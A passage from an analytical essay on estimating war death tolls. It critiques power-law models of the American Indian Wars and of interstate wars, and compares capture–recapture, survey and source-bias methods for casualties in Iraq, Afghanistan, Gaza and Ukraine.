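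Gillespie gives two reasons for the difference. Friedman ignored rounding, and his bootstrap redrew the recorded battles each time, while Gillespie kept them fixed. Keeping them fixed rules out totals below the number of casualties already recorded, and some of Friedman's repetitions apparently produced such totals. But this mainly affects the spread of the estimates, and Friedman's central figure of 53,361 did not come from the bootstrap. Friedman's assumption that the large battles were all recorded probably matters too. With the simulation's values, there would be about 320 battles with 20 or more casualties, and nearly 60 of them would be missing from the record. If there were more large battles, the same curve also implies more small ones.

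Both of Gillespie's exponents are around 2.1, with the Native American one slightly lower. Friedman's exponent was higher for Native American casualties (2.21) than for US casualties (2.00), and Gillespie doesn't discuss why his order is different. He finds a similar exponent for both sides plausible because the largest possible loss in one battle was about the same for each.

### How much of the answer comes from the data

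Alpha, lambda and mu are hard to estimate separately. If alpha is a little higher, the curve has more small battles, so the chance of recording each one must be lower to leave the same number in the record. The article reports correlations of about 0.8 between the three, presumably ignoring the sign.

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that any model of under-reported counts has this problem unless it adds assumptions. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) shows that an analyst can separate the true event rate from the reporting rate by using either informative priors or some counts that are known to be complete. Gillespie's large battles serve as the complete counts, since under his formula almost all of them are recorded.

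The large battles therefore play much the same role here as they did for Friedman. They set the height of the curve, and alpha extends it down to a single casualty. The curve implies thousands of one-casualty battles, and lambda is roughly the 166 in the record divided by that number. The estimate of 1% depends on the curve's assumed shape, so it is not independent evidence about how well anyone recorded skirmishes. If the true curve bent downwards at small sizes, fewer skirmishes would be missing and lambda would be higher.

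Gillespie's earlier work shows that the formula can fit well when nothing is missing. In 2014, he multiplied a power law by almost the same rising function, with an extra squared term, to describe how often each word occurs in *Moby Dick*. The fit was excellent, although the novel isn't missing any words. Words that occur only a few times are just scarcer than a power law implies. In that paper, he called the function a description of the difference between the curve and the data. He took it as a measure of what was missing only in the casualty data, and he noted that this required the true distribution to be a power law.

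He did check several other choices. Uniform priors on lambda and mu did not substantially change the casualty estimates. The posterior values of alpha stayed below 2.5, so the upper limit of 3 had no effect. Adding a squared term to the reporting formula, or replacing the formula with a logistic curve, led to similar conclusions. The logistic curve as printed, 1 / (1 + exp(−mu × x)), never falls below one half, so it could not give a 1% chance of recording a one-casualty battle. The 2014 version has an extra constant that would allow this, and the later article may simply have left it out.

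In all these formulas, the chance that a battle was recorded rises with its size and approaches 100%. Gillespie did not try a formula in which that chance levels off below 100%, as it would if some battles of every size were missing.

Friedman had already tried a version of the model, which Gillespie suggested to him in correspondence. His trial run estimated 58,000 Native American casualties with a standard error of about 7,000, about half the one from his bootstrap. The standard error is smaller partly because the model uses small battles as well as large ones, and partly because it assumes a formula for how recording depends on a battle's size. Friedman warned that the estimate might be sensitive to this formula, and the standard error doesn't include the chance that the formula is wrong.

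Seismologists use the same kind of model because their instruments miss small earthquakes. Some seismologists multiply the usual law for earthquake sizes by a detection probability instead of discarding all earthquakes below some size. *A New Model for the Distribution of Observable Earthquake Magnitudes* (2018) extends this approach to changing conditions and sensor networks. *Unifying the Gutenberg-Richter Law with Probabilistic Catalog Completeness* (2025) describes several curves for the detection probability, including one from 1993 whose shape can be interpreted in terms of instrument sensitivity and background noise. Gillespie's formula has a plausible general shape, but he offers no comparable reason for its exact form.

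### A million casualties

Gillespie says that the power law was perhaps his strongest assumption. To test it, he replaced it with a lognormal distribution and ran the model again. The US total stayed broadly similar. The median Native American total rose from 66,000 to about a million. (The 66,000 sits oddly with the average of 60,000 that he gives elsewhere, because a distribution with a long upper tail normally has an average above its median. The two figures may come from different runs.)

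When Friedman made the same substitution, his total fell to 36,892. His cut-off kept the number of large battles fixed. Gillespie let the reporting probability vary at every size, so changing the curve could also change the estimated number of missing large and medium-sized battles.

He attributes the extreme totals to the "perhaps unreasonable flat priors" on the two lognormal parameters. A flat prior treats absurd values as just as plausible as sensible ones, so only the data can exclude them. The data do this poorly here, because multiplying a lognormal curve by battle size gives another lognormal curve. If the recorded sizes look lognormal, the record may be complete, or most battles may have been smaller, with a chance of being recorded that was proportional to their size.

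Gillespie's formula allows the second possibility. When lambda equals mu and both are tiny, w(x) is almost exactly mu × x. Each recorded battle with x casualties then stands for 1 / (mu × x) real ones, which together have 1 / mu casualties. With mu at 0.001, the 1,297 recorded battles would stand for about 1.3 million casualties. A battle with 20 casualties would have had a 2% chance of being recorded, which is very hard to believe, but the shape of the recorded curve doesn't rule it out. The article does not report which parameter values produced the million, so this may be only part of the explanation.

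The original model avoids this trouble, even though multiplying a power law by x also gives a power law. The Native American record has too few small battles to follow a power law, so if the true sizes do follow one, the reporting formula has to account for the shortage. This stops mu from becoming very small. A lognormal curve can account for the shortage by itself, so the data then provide little information about recording. The US total probably changed little because the priors make very poor recording of US losses unlikely.

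Flat priors have caused similar problems elsewhere. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) notes that a flat prior on the reporting probability, combined with a common vague prior on the event rate, gives an infinite expected number of true events. That study set both priors using outside information. Gillespie could have done something similar, for example by ruling out a recording probability of 2% for a battle with 20 casualties. The lognormal total would then have been much lower, by an amount that depends on the prior.

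The two lognormal totals differ by a factor of about 27, even though they use the same battles and the same family of curves. Most of that gap comes from what each author assumed about recording, so a low total from Friedman's lognormal does not show that the true figure is low. Although the million is not a serious estimate of casualties, it shows that Gillespie's 60,000 depends on the power law holding down to the smallest fights. His checks varied the priors and the reporting formula but kept that assumption.

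The article on the Indian Wars doesn't compare how well the two curves fit the casualties, though it would help to know. In his 2014 paper, Gillespie compared them on two other data sets, citations to scientific papers and tagged pictures. Lognormal models fit both data sets better than the power law with its rising function. For the pictures, the best model was a plain lognormal with no rising function.

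### Later work

Tkacova, Idler and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, studied 3,303 deadly events in Colombia from 1989 to 2018 and found an exponent of 2.54. They suggest that a power law makes it possible to infer missing deaths, and say that the Bayesian model successfully filled the gaps for the American Indian Wars, but they did not apply it to Colombia. "Successfully" is too strong, since nobody has a true count for the Indian Wars to compare with Gillespie's total.

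Tkacova and colleagues' results raise a problem for his model, which uses one exponent per side for more than a century of fighting across a continent. For 1989 to 1999, the exponents of seven Colombian regions ranged from 1.92 to 3.28. When they assigned events to regions at random, the average exponents stayed between 2.39 and 2.50. Comparing these two ranges overstates the evidence for regional differences, because individual random regions varied much more than the averages did. Three of the seven real regions were more than one standard deviation from the random average, and chance alone would produce about two.

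If exponents differ within a war, a single power law will tend to give too low a total. Groups with low exponents account for most of the very large battles, and groups with high exponents account for most of the small ones, so a curve fitted to the large battles is too flat and predicts too few small ones. Friedman's results are consistent with this. The Native American total rose every time he fitted separate curves by period, region or tribe population.

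Gillespie's error layers also don't account for battles that a source has merged. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports that conflict data often contain composite records, single entries that combine several events. Ten skirmishes with one casualty each may appear as one battle with ten. No casualties are lost, but the record has nine battles too few and one that is too large. A counting error can't represent this, and the model would treat the entry as a real medium-sized battle when it estimates the curve.

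Other work on modern wars still fits models only to the larger events. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) estimates its exponents from events above a cut-off and treats severity as continuous partly because reports often give round numbers such as 20, 50 or 100. Gillespie suggested applying his model to recent wars such as Iraq. For those wars, a researcher could estimate the reporting probability directly by comparing two lists of the same events, instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

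## Two centuries of wars: how much of the total lies in the largest events

Friedman and Gillespie treated each battle as one event. From about 1940 until his death in 1953, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson instead treated each war as one event. He tried to count everyone who died through another person's deliberate act between about 1820 and 1950, in murders as well as wars.

The two World Wars account for about 36 million of these deaths, or 60%, according to *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002). Quarrels that killed one to three people account for 9.7 million, or about 16%. Quarrels of sizes in between, including more than 300 other wars, account for less than a quarter.

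Richardson described event sizes with two power laws. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), the exponent was about 2.4 for events with up to about 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones. Because one exponent is above 2 and the other is below it, deaths are concentrated in the smallest and largest events. The data are least reliable for mid-sized events such as riots and raids, which historians considered too small to cover and criminologists too political. Richardson filled that gap partly by interpolation and admitted that the results were weak.

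The name "Richardson's law" now usually refers to the upper part of his curve, the power law for wars.

### The modern fit

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a fit that Clauset first published in 2018. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which counts only military deaths and has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He used the same fitting procedure as Friedman and found an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 (0.53 on a cumulative plot) for the 51 wars with 7,061 or more deaths. The power law passed the plausibility test, with p = 0.78.

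With this exponent, wars ten times as large are only 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold band of sizes has about three times as many deaths as the band below. If we cap the curve at the size of the Second World War (16.6 million battle deaths), wars with between 7,061 and 70,610 deaths make up 70% of wars above the cut-off but only 5% of the deaths.

Below 7,061 deaths, the list has fewer wars than the curve predicts. Suppose the missing wars happened but went unrecorded, as Friedman assumed for skirmishes. Extending the curve down to 1,000 deaths gives about 144 wars, 49 more than the list has. At an average of about 2,600 deaths each, the extra wars would add roughly 130,000 deaths, less than 1% of the toll of the Second World War. Even if we extend the curve to clashes with a single death, all the events below the cut-off add up to only about 400,000 deaths.

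That last figure is too low as an estimate of all small-scale killing, since Richardson counted millions of murders. The exponent for wars does not hold for events as small as murders, so we can use it to show that missing small wars hardly affect the total, but not to estimate the effect of missing murders.

### Why the average does not settle

Clauset illustrates the problem with an imaginary country where the average height is 1.7 metres, the same as in the United States, but heights follow a power law. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would get a low average for a long time, until one giant raised it abruptly.

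A single very large war can greatly raise the average death toll. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 93,334 battle deaths per war for the 38 interstate wars since 1946. One more war the size of the Second World War would raise that average to about 517,000.

With an exponent of 1.53, each doubling of the number of wars raises their typical average size by about 85%, until the largest wars approach some physical limit.

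### Cirillo and Taleb's capped mean

Cirillo and Taleb use the world's population as that ceiling. Their 565 conflicts each killed more than 3,000 people, and their counts include civilians. They estimate the mean in four steps:

1. They scale each conflict to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed an estimated 13 million people when about 240 million were alive, so it becomes a conflict with about 390 million deaths.
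2. They stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. A conflict with Y deaths gets the value Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)), where H is 7.2 billion and L is the smallest size included. This barely changes most wars: 390 million becomes 400 million. But a war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would become 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would become 33 billion.
3. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which behaves like a power law at large sizes, to the stretched values above 145,000. Their estimate corresponds to an exponent of 1.63. On this scale, the mean is infinite.
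4. They convert the curve back into deaths with Y = H − (H − L) × exp((L − Z) / H). No war on the converted curve can kill more than 7.2 billion people, so they can calculate a finite mean.

The stretching lets them use standard methods for heavy tails, which assume no ceiling. They call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, 2.08 times the average of 17.7 million in the data.

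Their formula gives a mean of only about 30 million and a ratio of about 1.7 when used with their printed estimates, which is still a large correction. Their ratio of 2.88 for conflicts above 50,000 deaths is less convincing. Including smaller conflicts should lower the shadow mean about as much as the recorded average, but the shadow mean in their table stays at 36.8 million.

Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact ceiling matters little. The shape of the curve just below it matters much more, because about 60% of the mean, on the published estimates, comes from wars that would kill more than 19% of humanity, the largest share killed by any war in the data. A conflict with more than 145,000 deaths has only about a 0.5% chance of growing that large, and there are no data to show whether the curve still holds for wars of that size.

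The shadow mean is therefore a guide to what future wars might cost and does not raise the toll of past ones.

### Unreliable and missing wars

Death estimates for old wars vary widely, and even for the Second World War, Cirillo and Taleb list a minimum of 48 million and a maximum of 85 million. They drew a random value between the minimum and maximum for each conflict and refitted the curve, which barely changed the exponent. They also ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly deleted up to 10% of the conflicts above 25,000 deaths. The uncapped mean remained infinite in more than 99% of these trials. The exceptions arose when the deleted conflicts were mostly the very largest, such as the World Wars.

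These checks support the exponent but provide little evidence about the total. If a third of all conflicts were missing at random, the exponent and the mean would stay about the same, while the true total would be 50% higher than the recorded one. Many early conflicts are probably missing. Of the 565 recorded conflicts, 504 began after 1500, about one a year, compared with one every 24 years before then. Smaller populations may explain some of this difference, but Cirillo and Taleb attribute the apparent increase mostly to poor early records.

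What counts as one war is also unclear. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under the name "Mongol invasions", and Fagan and colleagues ask whether the fronts of the Second World War should be separate events. Splitting a war changes the number of events, the mean deaths per event and possibly the exponent, but not the total number of deaths.

A dataset's rules can exclude large wars. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the interstate list in Correlates of War includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also excludes the Taiping rebellion in China, which killed about 20 million people by the usual estimate, although other lists in the same project cover part of it. A correction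 for missing small wars would not recover any of these.

### Has the curve changed?

Fitting one curve to two centuries of wars assumes the process behind them stayed the same. Many scholars think war has become less deadly since 1945 or 1950. Clauset tested this by keeping the dates of the 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the whole list. Long periods with few large wars were common in these simulated histories, and the chance of one as quiet as 1940 to 2003 was 62%. He estimates that the quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

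Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, reply that failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. Wars with more than 5 million battle deaths could have become almost impossible after 1945, and the data would look the same, since no later war came close to that size. This matters for expected harm because wars above 5 million deaths account for 44% of the deaths on Clauset's curve when it is capped at the size of the Second World War.

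Spagat and van Weezel found almost identical exponents before and after 1945 (1.54 and 1.55). They could reject the hypothesis of no change only after moving the break to 1950, dividing deaths by world population and adding civil wars. They criticised Cirillo and Taleb for refusing to let other researchers examine their data. They also noted that a change late in a 2,000-year series could easily go unnoticed.

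Studies that search for the date of a change often find one near 1950. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, identified 1950 as the most likely date, although Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that it could have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks at 1913 and 1946, but this is weaker support because the method favours dates near those the analyst supplies, here 1914 and 1939.

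Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used Project Mars, a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, we would expect about 82 wars from 1951 to 2011, but there were 49 (p < 0.0001). The evidence of a decline is weaker for wars above the median size, with p just above 0.03. For the largest quarter of wars, they found no good evidence of a decline, but their test had little chance of detecting one. Since that quarter accounts for nearly all the deaths, the strongest evidence of a decline is for wars that add little to the total.

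They also dispute the special status of the power law. In Clauset's data, a lognormal distribution fits the large wars about as well as a power law does, and a more flexible curve, the generalised gamma, fits the full list better. The comparison over the full list is not quite fair to Clauset, who claimed a power law only above 7,061 deaths. The choice of curve matters much less for past wars than it did for Friedman, because the largest wars are already on the list, but it matters a great deal for future wars, because the curves diverge beyond the largest recorded war.

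### Events inside modern wars

The exponents are higher for events within wars. Spagat and colleagues found a median of 2.5 for 273 modern conflicts, and the exponents for 60 terrorist organisations clustered around the same value. With an exponent of 2.5, events with at least 10 deaths are about 2.8 times as common as events with at least 20.

*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* removed composite records, which combine several events in one entry, before fitting. This can make a large difference. In the Angola data, 36% of the entries were composite, and removing them raised the p-value for the power law from 0.14 to 0.81. Another dataset, ACLED, records ten deaths when the number is unknown, which produces an artificial spike at ten.

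The same paper explains how events with exponents near 2.5 can add up to wars with exponents near 1.5. It simulates 1,000 wars, giving each a random number of events and an exponent drawn from a bell curve centred on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fitting the total deaths per war in samples of 100 wars gave exponents mostly between 1.5 and 1.7. The largest wars had both many events and an unusually low exponent. The simulation shows that the two findings are compatible, but about one simulated war in six is given an exponent below 2, so some of the heavy tail is built into the assumptions.

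Clauset and colleagues propose escalation as the mechanism. In their data, a war's annual deaths sometimes rise or fall tenfold or more from one year to the next. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very deadly, which may be why few of them reach the size of the largest interstate wars.

### What the exponents imply for totals

| What counts as one event | Exponent | Deaths in each tenfold band, compared with the band below |
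|---|---|---|
| Richardson's quarrels, up to about 1,000 deaths | 2.4 | 0.4 times |
| Events within modern conflicts | 2.5 | 0.3 times |
| Interstate wars, 7,061 or more battle deaths | 1.53 | 3 times |
| Cirillo and Taleb's conflicts, well below the ceiling | 1.63 | 2.3 times |

Correcting for missing small events can therefore raise a total built from battles severalfold, but it hardly changes a total built from wars. An error in the death toll of one very large war can outweigh all the missing small wars. The minimum and maximum estimates for the Second World War differ by 37 million deaths.

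But a war's death toll is a sum over battles, massacres and individual killings. If every war's toll omits a third of its deaths because nobody recorded the small clashes, the exponent stays the same but the total is a third too low. Adding small wars to the list would not correct this, because the missing deaths belong to wars already on it.

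## Iraq, Afghanistan and Gaza: checking a casualty record against other sources

To estimate how many deaths a war's toll leaves out, a researcher can compare it with a second source. If a list built from press reports contains 40 of the 100 killings in an army's log, its reporting probability for killings like those is about 40%. This method doesn't require assuming a power law, but the researcher must be able to tell whether two entries describe the same killing. The killings in the log must also be no more newsworthy than the ones the army missed.

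### Iraq: one pair of lists, two match rates

In October 2010, WikiLeaks published US military logs that list 66,081 civilian deaths in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. A day later, Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) compared them with the project's own database of civilian deaths, compiled mainly from press reports. The project's staff looked for matches to all 239 civilian logs with 20 or more deaths and to a random sample of 300 smaller ones. In *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013) made the same comparison with a sample of 2,500 fatal incidents. The results agree for large events but differ greatly for small ones.

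| | Carpenter and colleagues | Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest events | 17% of incidents with one death | about 73% of deaths in logs with one or two deaths |
| Largest events | 94% of incidents with 20 or more deaths | over 95% of deaths in logs with 10 or more deaths |
| All deaths in the comparison | 46% | 81% |

The logs contain nearly six single killings for every one that is also in the database, according to the first set of figures, or about 1.4 according to the second.

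In *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, Ball and Price trace much of the gap to composite records. One database entry, for example, records only that 35 bodies were found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs also list 35 bodies in Baghdad that day, in 27 separate reports. Iraq Body Count treated these as the same deaths, but the two sources may overlap only in part, and without names nobody can check. Carpenter and colleagues worked from a shortened version of the logs, which probably lacked some notes about bodies taken to a morgue, so they had less chance of linking such reports to a composite record.

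Ball and Price think that Iraq Body Count matched too freely and that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some matches. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Matching War Deaths Across Lists* (2019), Dougherty and Michael Spagat, who works closely with Iraq Body Count, blame only Carpenter and colleagues, who they say did a terrible job of matching. The true rate for single killings could lie anywhere between the two figures. Both comparisons still support the general shape of Gillespie's reporting formula, in which the chance of recording an event rises towards 100% as the event gets larger.

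Events with more victims also had more news sources. In Ball and Price's corrected data, which cover February of four years, events with one victim had an average of 2.8 sources, those with 6 to 14 victims had 7.6, and those with 15 or more had 12.5. More than a quarter of the single killings had only one source, so many others probably had none, but Ball and Price know of no way to work out how many. Journalists follow up each other's stories, so a second report of a killing is not an independent discovery of it.

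Coverage varied with the location and type of violence as well as the size of the event. Carpenter and colleagues report that events in less violent areas were much more likely to appear in both sources. Ball told the Columbia Journalism Review that Iraq Body Count was very good at covering bombs in markets, but that quiet assassinations and skirmishes away from Baghdad often got little or no coverage.

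One of the armies involved kept the military logs, but they too can miss very large losses of civilian life. They record almost no civilian deaths from the two US assaults on Fallujah in 2004, for which Iraq Body Count has evidence of at least 1,226. They do list almost 800 "enemy" deaths there, so some of the civilians may have been recorded as enemies.

### Afghanistan: reporting where there is a phone signal

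Suppose that two Afghan districts each have 100 insurgent attacks, and that the press reports 60 from the district with mobile phone coverage and 30 from the one without. A researcher using press reports would conclude that phones double the violence. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested whether this happens. He took a military dataset with almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and coded which of them had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to appear. In the press data, coverage went with more violence, but in the military data it had no effect. (The abstract of the full article, Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, is more cautious and attributes the apparent effect only "partly" to reporting.)

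Few wars have a military dataset to check against, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only press data. He assumes that an attack with 20 deaths makes the news whether or not anyone nearby has a phone signal. If phones seem to increase small attacks but not large ones, the likely cause is reporting. He found that pattern in data on Africa from a 2013 study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), where several variants of the test gave no sign of reporting bias. Like Friedman's correction, the test assumes that a large enough event will be reported despite any other obstacle. If phone coverage affected the reporting of large attacks too, the test could miss the bias.

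*Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* finds that access to communications improved reporting of African events only very slightly. But it measures how precisely reports date each event, so it covers only events that somebody reported. Phones could still make a large difference to whether an attack is recorded at all.

Weidmann also checked the details of attacks that did make the news. In Good Authority, he describes 1,077 clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 that appear in both press and military data. The press-based location was within 15 kilometres of the military one for only about half of the clashes, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. Casualty counts agreed in about half of the cases, and where they differed, the press was as likely to overcount as to undercount. This lack of bias is better than the Uppsala coders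 expected, since they told Vesco and colleagues that recorded deaths are usually too low. The press and military data probably disagree somewhat more than these figures show, because two reports with very different places and numbers are hard to recognise as the same clash.

### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Researchers can also use two lists to estimate how many deaths both missed. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

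Suppose a hospital list has 400 names, a collection of obituaries has 300, and 120 names are on both. The hospital list has 120 of the 300 people with obituaries, or 40%. If it also has 40% of everyone else who died, the total is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000:

total = first list × second list / overlap = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two lists have 580 different names between them, so 420 deaths are on neither.

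This works only if the matching is correct. If misspelt names hide 30 of the 120 matches, the overlap falls to 90 and the estimate rises to 1,333. If the researcher instead links 30 extra pairs by mistake, the overlap rises to 150 and the estimate falls to 800. False entries also distort the estimate. Adding 40 invented deaths to the hospital list, none of them with an obituary, raises it by 100, because each unmatched name also increases the estimated number of deaths missing from both lists.

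The lists also have to be independent, which means that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Write a and b for the chances of being on each list and c for the chance of being on both. With large lists, the estimate comes out close to

true total × (a × b) / c

If the lists are independent, c equals a × b and the estimate is right. If families tend to post an obituary after a hospital has confirmed the death, the lists are positively dependent, so c is larger than a × b and the estimate is too low. In the example, an overlap of 180 instead of 120 would give an estimate of 667 deaths when the true number was 1,000.

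Unequal chances of being listed have the same effect, even if neither list influences the other. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 deaths happened in public, with a 60% chance of being on each list, and 500 happened out of sight, with a 10% chance. Each list then has 350 names. The overlap is 180 public deaths and 5 hidden ones, so the estimate is 350 × 350 / 185, or 662. A researcher who knew which deaths were public could apply the formula to each group separately and get 500 both times. Unequal chances on one list don't bias the estimate if the chances are equal on the other and the lists are otherwise independent. If one list tends to catch the deaths that the other tends to miss, the estimate is too high. With 60% and 10% swapped between the groups on the second list, the overlap is 60 and the estimate is 2,042.

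No version of the formula can count deaths that had no chance of being on any list. Adding 200 such deaths to the example would not change any number in the calculation.

For Iraq, Iraq Body Count estimated that about 64,000 civilian deaths were in both its database and the logs, 27,000 were only in the database and 15,000 were only in the logs. The formula gives a total of 112,000, including 6,000 deaths on neither list. If the overlap were instead 46% of the deaths in the logs, as in Carpenter and colleagues' sample, the total would be about 197,000. The choice of matching method therefore changes the total by about 85,000 deaths. The lists also probably aren't independent. According to the BBC's *Wikileaks*, Les Roberts, Carpenter's co-author, thinks both lists have "the same lens", with many reports from the Iraqi government, too much coverage of Baghdad and too few single killings. That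 would make both totals too low.

With only two lists, an analyst can't tell whether being on one affects a person's chance of being on the other. Two lists give three counts (first list only, second list only, both), and the formula needs all three to estimate the total and each list's chance of including a person. Three lists give seven counts, which is enough to allow for dependence between each pair. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* allowed for dependence among three lists because two of them drew on social media. The analyst still has to assume something about the people on no list, and the study warns that all three lists may have missed deaths in smaller towns and outlying regions.

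### Gaza: three lists and a household survey

In 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues published a capture–recapture estimate for Gaza in *The Lancet*. *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll 40% higher than recorded* (Lawler, 2025) describes their three lists: bodies that hospitals and morgues had identified, deaths that relatives had reported through a health ministry website, and obituaries on social media. The team used the overlaps between the lists to estimate 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877.

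The ministry's count was missing 41% of the estimated deaths. This makes the estimate 70% higher than the count, so the headline's "40% higher" is a mistake. The estimate leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and lack of medical care, as well as missing people, including about 10,000 whom the United Nations believed to be under rubble.

Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so a death on one may have been more likely to appear on the other. The third list allowed the researchers to model this dependence, but the estimate varies with the model chosen. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) points out that several plausible models of the same lists gave ranges that together ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Spagat told the NZ Herald that the total was "a lot more uncertain than I think comes out in the paper". In an earlier essay,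 *Accounting for Civilian Casualties*, Jewell, Spagat and Jewell suggested giving reasonable upper and lower bounds as well as the usual statistical range, but doubted that this would be practical in "an impatient world". Other statisticians were more satisfied. Ball called the Gaza figure "a good estimate", and Kevin McConway of the Open University found it "reasonably compelling", partly because the researchers had checked it with three other methods.

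eRaider's *Searching for high quality unbiased honest statistical research* rejects the study. It objects that the population of Gaza changed as people left and others were born, that the researchers had to match people from incomplete names, ages and identity numbers, and that none of the lists is an independent random sample. The first objection is weak, because the researchers were counting deaths, and somebody who has left Gaza is not a death that a list could miss. The other two are real problems, but they don't all push the total the same way. Missed matches make it too high, and positive dependence makes it too low. False deaths, or heart attacks that a hospital listed without a cause, would also make it too high. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* notes that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

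The best check on the estimate is a household survey, which doesn't rely on a list of deaths. Around the new year of 2025, interviewers working with Spagat and colleagues visited 2,000 households in Gaza and asked what had happened to everyone who lived in them on 6 October 2023. The answers covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95% range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, which is 35% lower. Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated that the ministry had missed 41% of deaths by June 2024. If that share had stayed the same, the total by January would have been about 83,000, which is within the survey's range.

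This agreement is strong evidence that the ministry missed a large share of deaths, because the two methods mostly fail for different reasons. A survey can count a death that no hospital, website or obituary recorded, as long as a relative survives to report it. King and Mukaigawara (2025) show in *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality* that families with no survivors never enter surveys of this general kind, which biases the estimates downwards unless the analyst corrects for it. Such families also have nobody at home to fill in the ministry's form, so both estimates may be too low for the same reason.

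The survey has other weaknesses. Its teams couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. If people who stayed died at a higher rate, the total could be 7% to 27% higher. The researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. One interview team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers attribute this team's high count to the places it visited, which included heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to families with casualties.

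Critics doubt that the sample was representative. In Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, the demographer DellaPergola and a colleague say location data show that interviewers mostly kept to main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas. They also complain, in The Jewish Chronicle's *How the study was supposed to work*, that nobody flagged the unusual team during fieldwork. The researchers reply that they saw the anomalies early and discussed them. Excluding that team changes the size of the undercount, but the estimate is still 31% above the ministry's count.

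### Ukraine: when the sources disagree about the number

In September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. The same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. Neither side had published a list of names to match, so capture–recapture could not be used. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,609 such claims from the first year of the full-scale war and fitted a Bayesian model in which every group of sources has its own bias. A bias of 0.3 means the group typically reports three deaths for every ten that occur. The bias can differ by type of loss and by which side suffered it, so the model allows for a government that understates its own dead and exaggerates the enemy's.

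The model also uses claims about one kind of loss to fill gaps in the data on another, since an army that is losing many armoured vehicles is probably losing many soldiers. It estimated about 76,700 Russian military deaths by 23 February 2023, with a 95% range of 38,700 to 139,800, and about 17,200 Ukrainian ones, with a range of 6,200 to 39,100. Russian sources reported 0.3 Russian deaths for each one estimated, and 4.3 Ukrainian deaths for each one estimated. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice the estimated number of Russian deaths, though the range for that ratio extends down to about 1, which would mean no exaggeration.

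Comparing claims can show how much sources disagree, but not which of them is right. If the true number of deaths were double the estimate and every source's bias were half as large, the model would predict exactly the same claims. Radford and colleagues choose between such possibilities with a prior that treats each source as unbiased unless the data indicate otherwise. If most sources are biased in the same direction, the estimate will be too. This is a particular concern here because 3,858 of the 4,609 claims came from Ukrainian sources. The evidence that Russian and Ukrainian sources contradict each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the death tolls.

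### Records that get better or worse over time

An incomplete record would still show whether deaths were rising or falling if it captured a constant share of them, but it may not if that share changes. When the share rises from 40% to 60% while the true number of deaths stays the same, recorded deaths rise by half.

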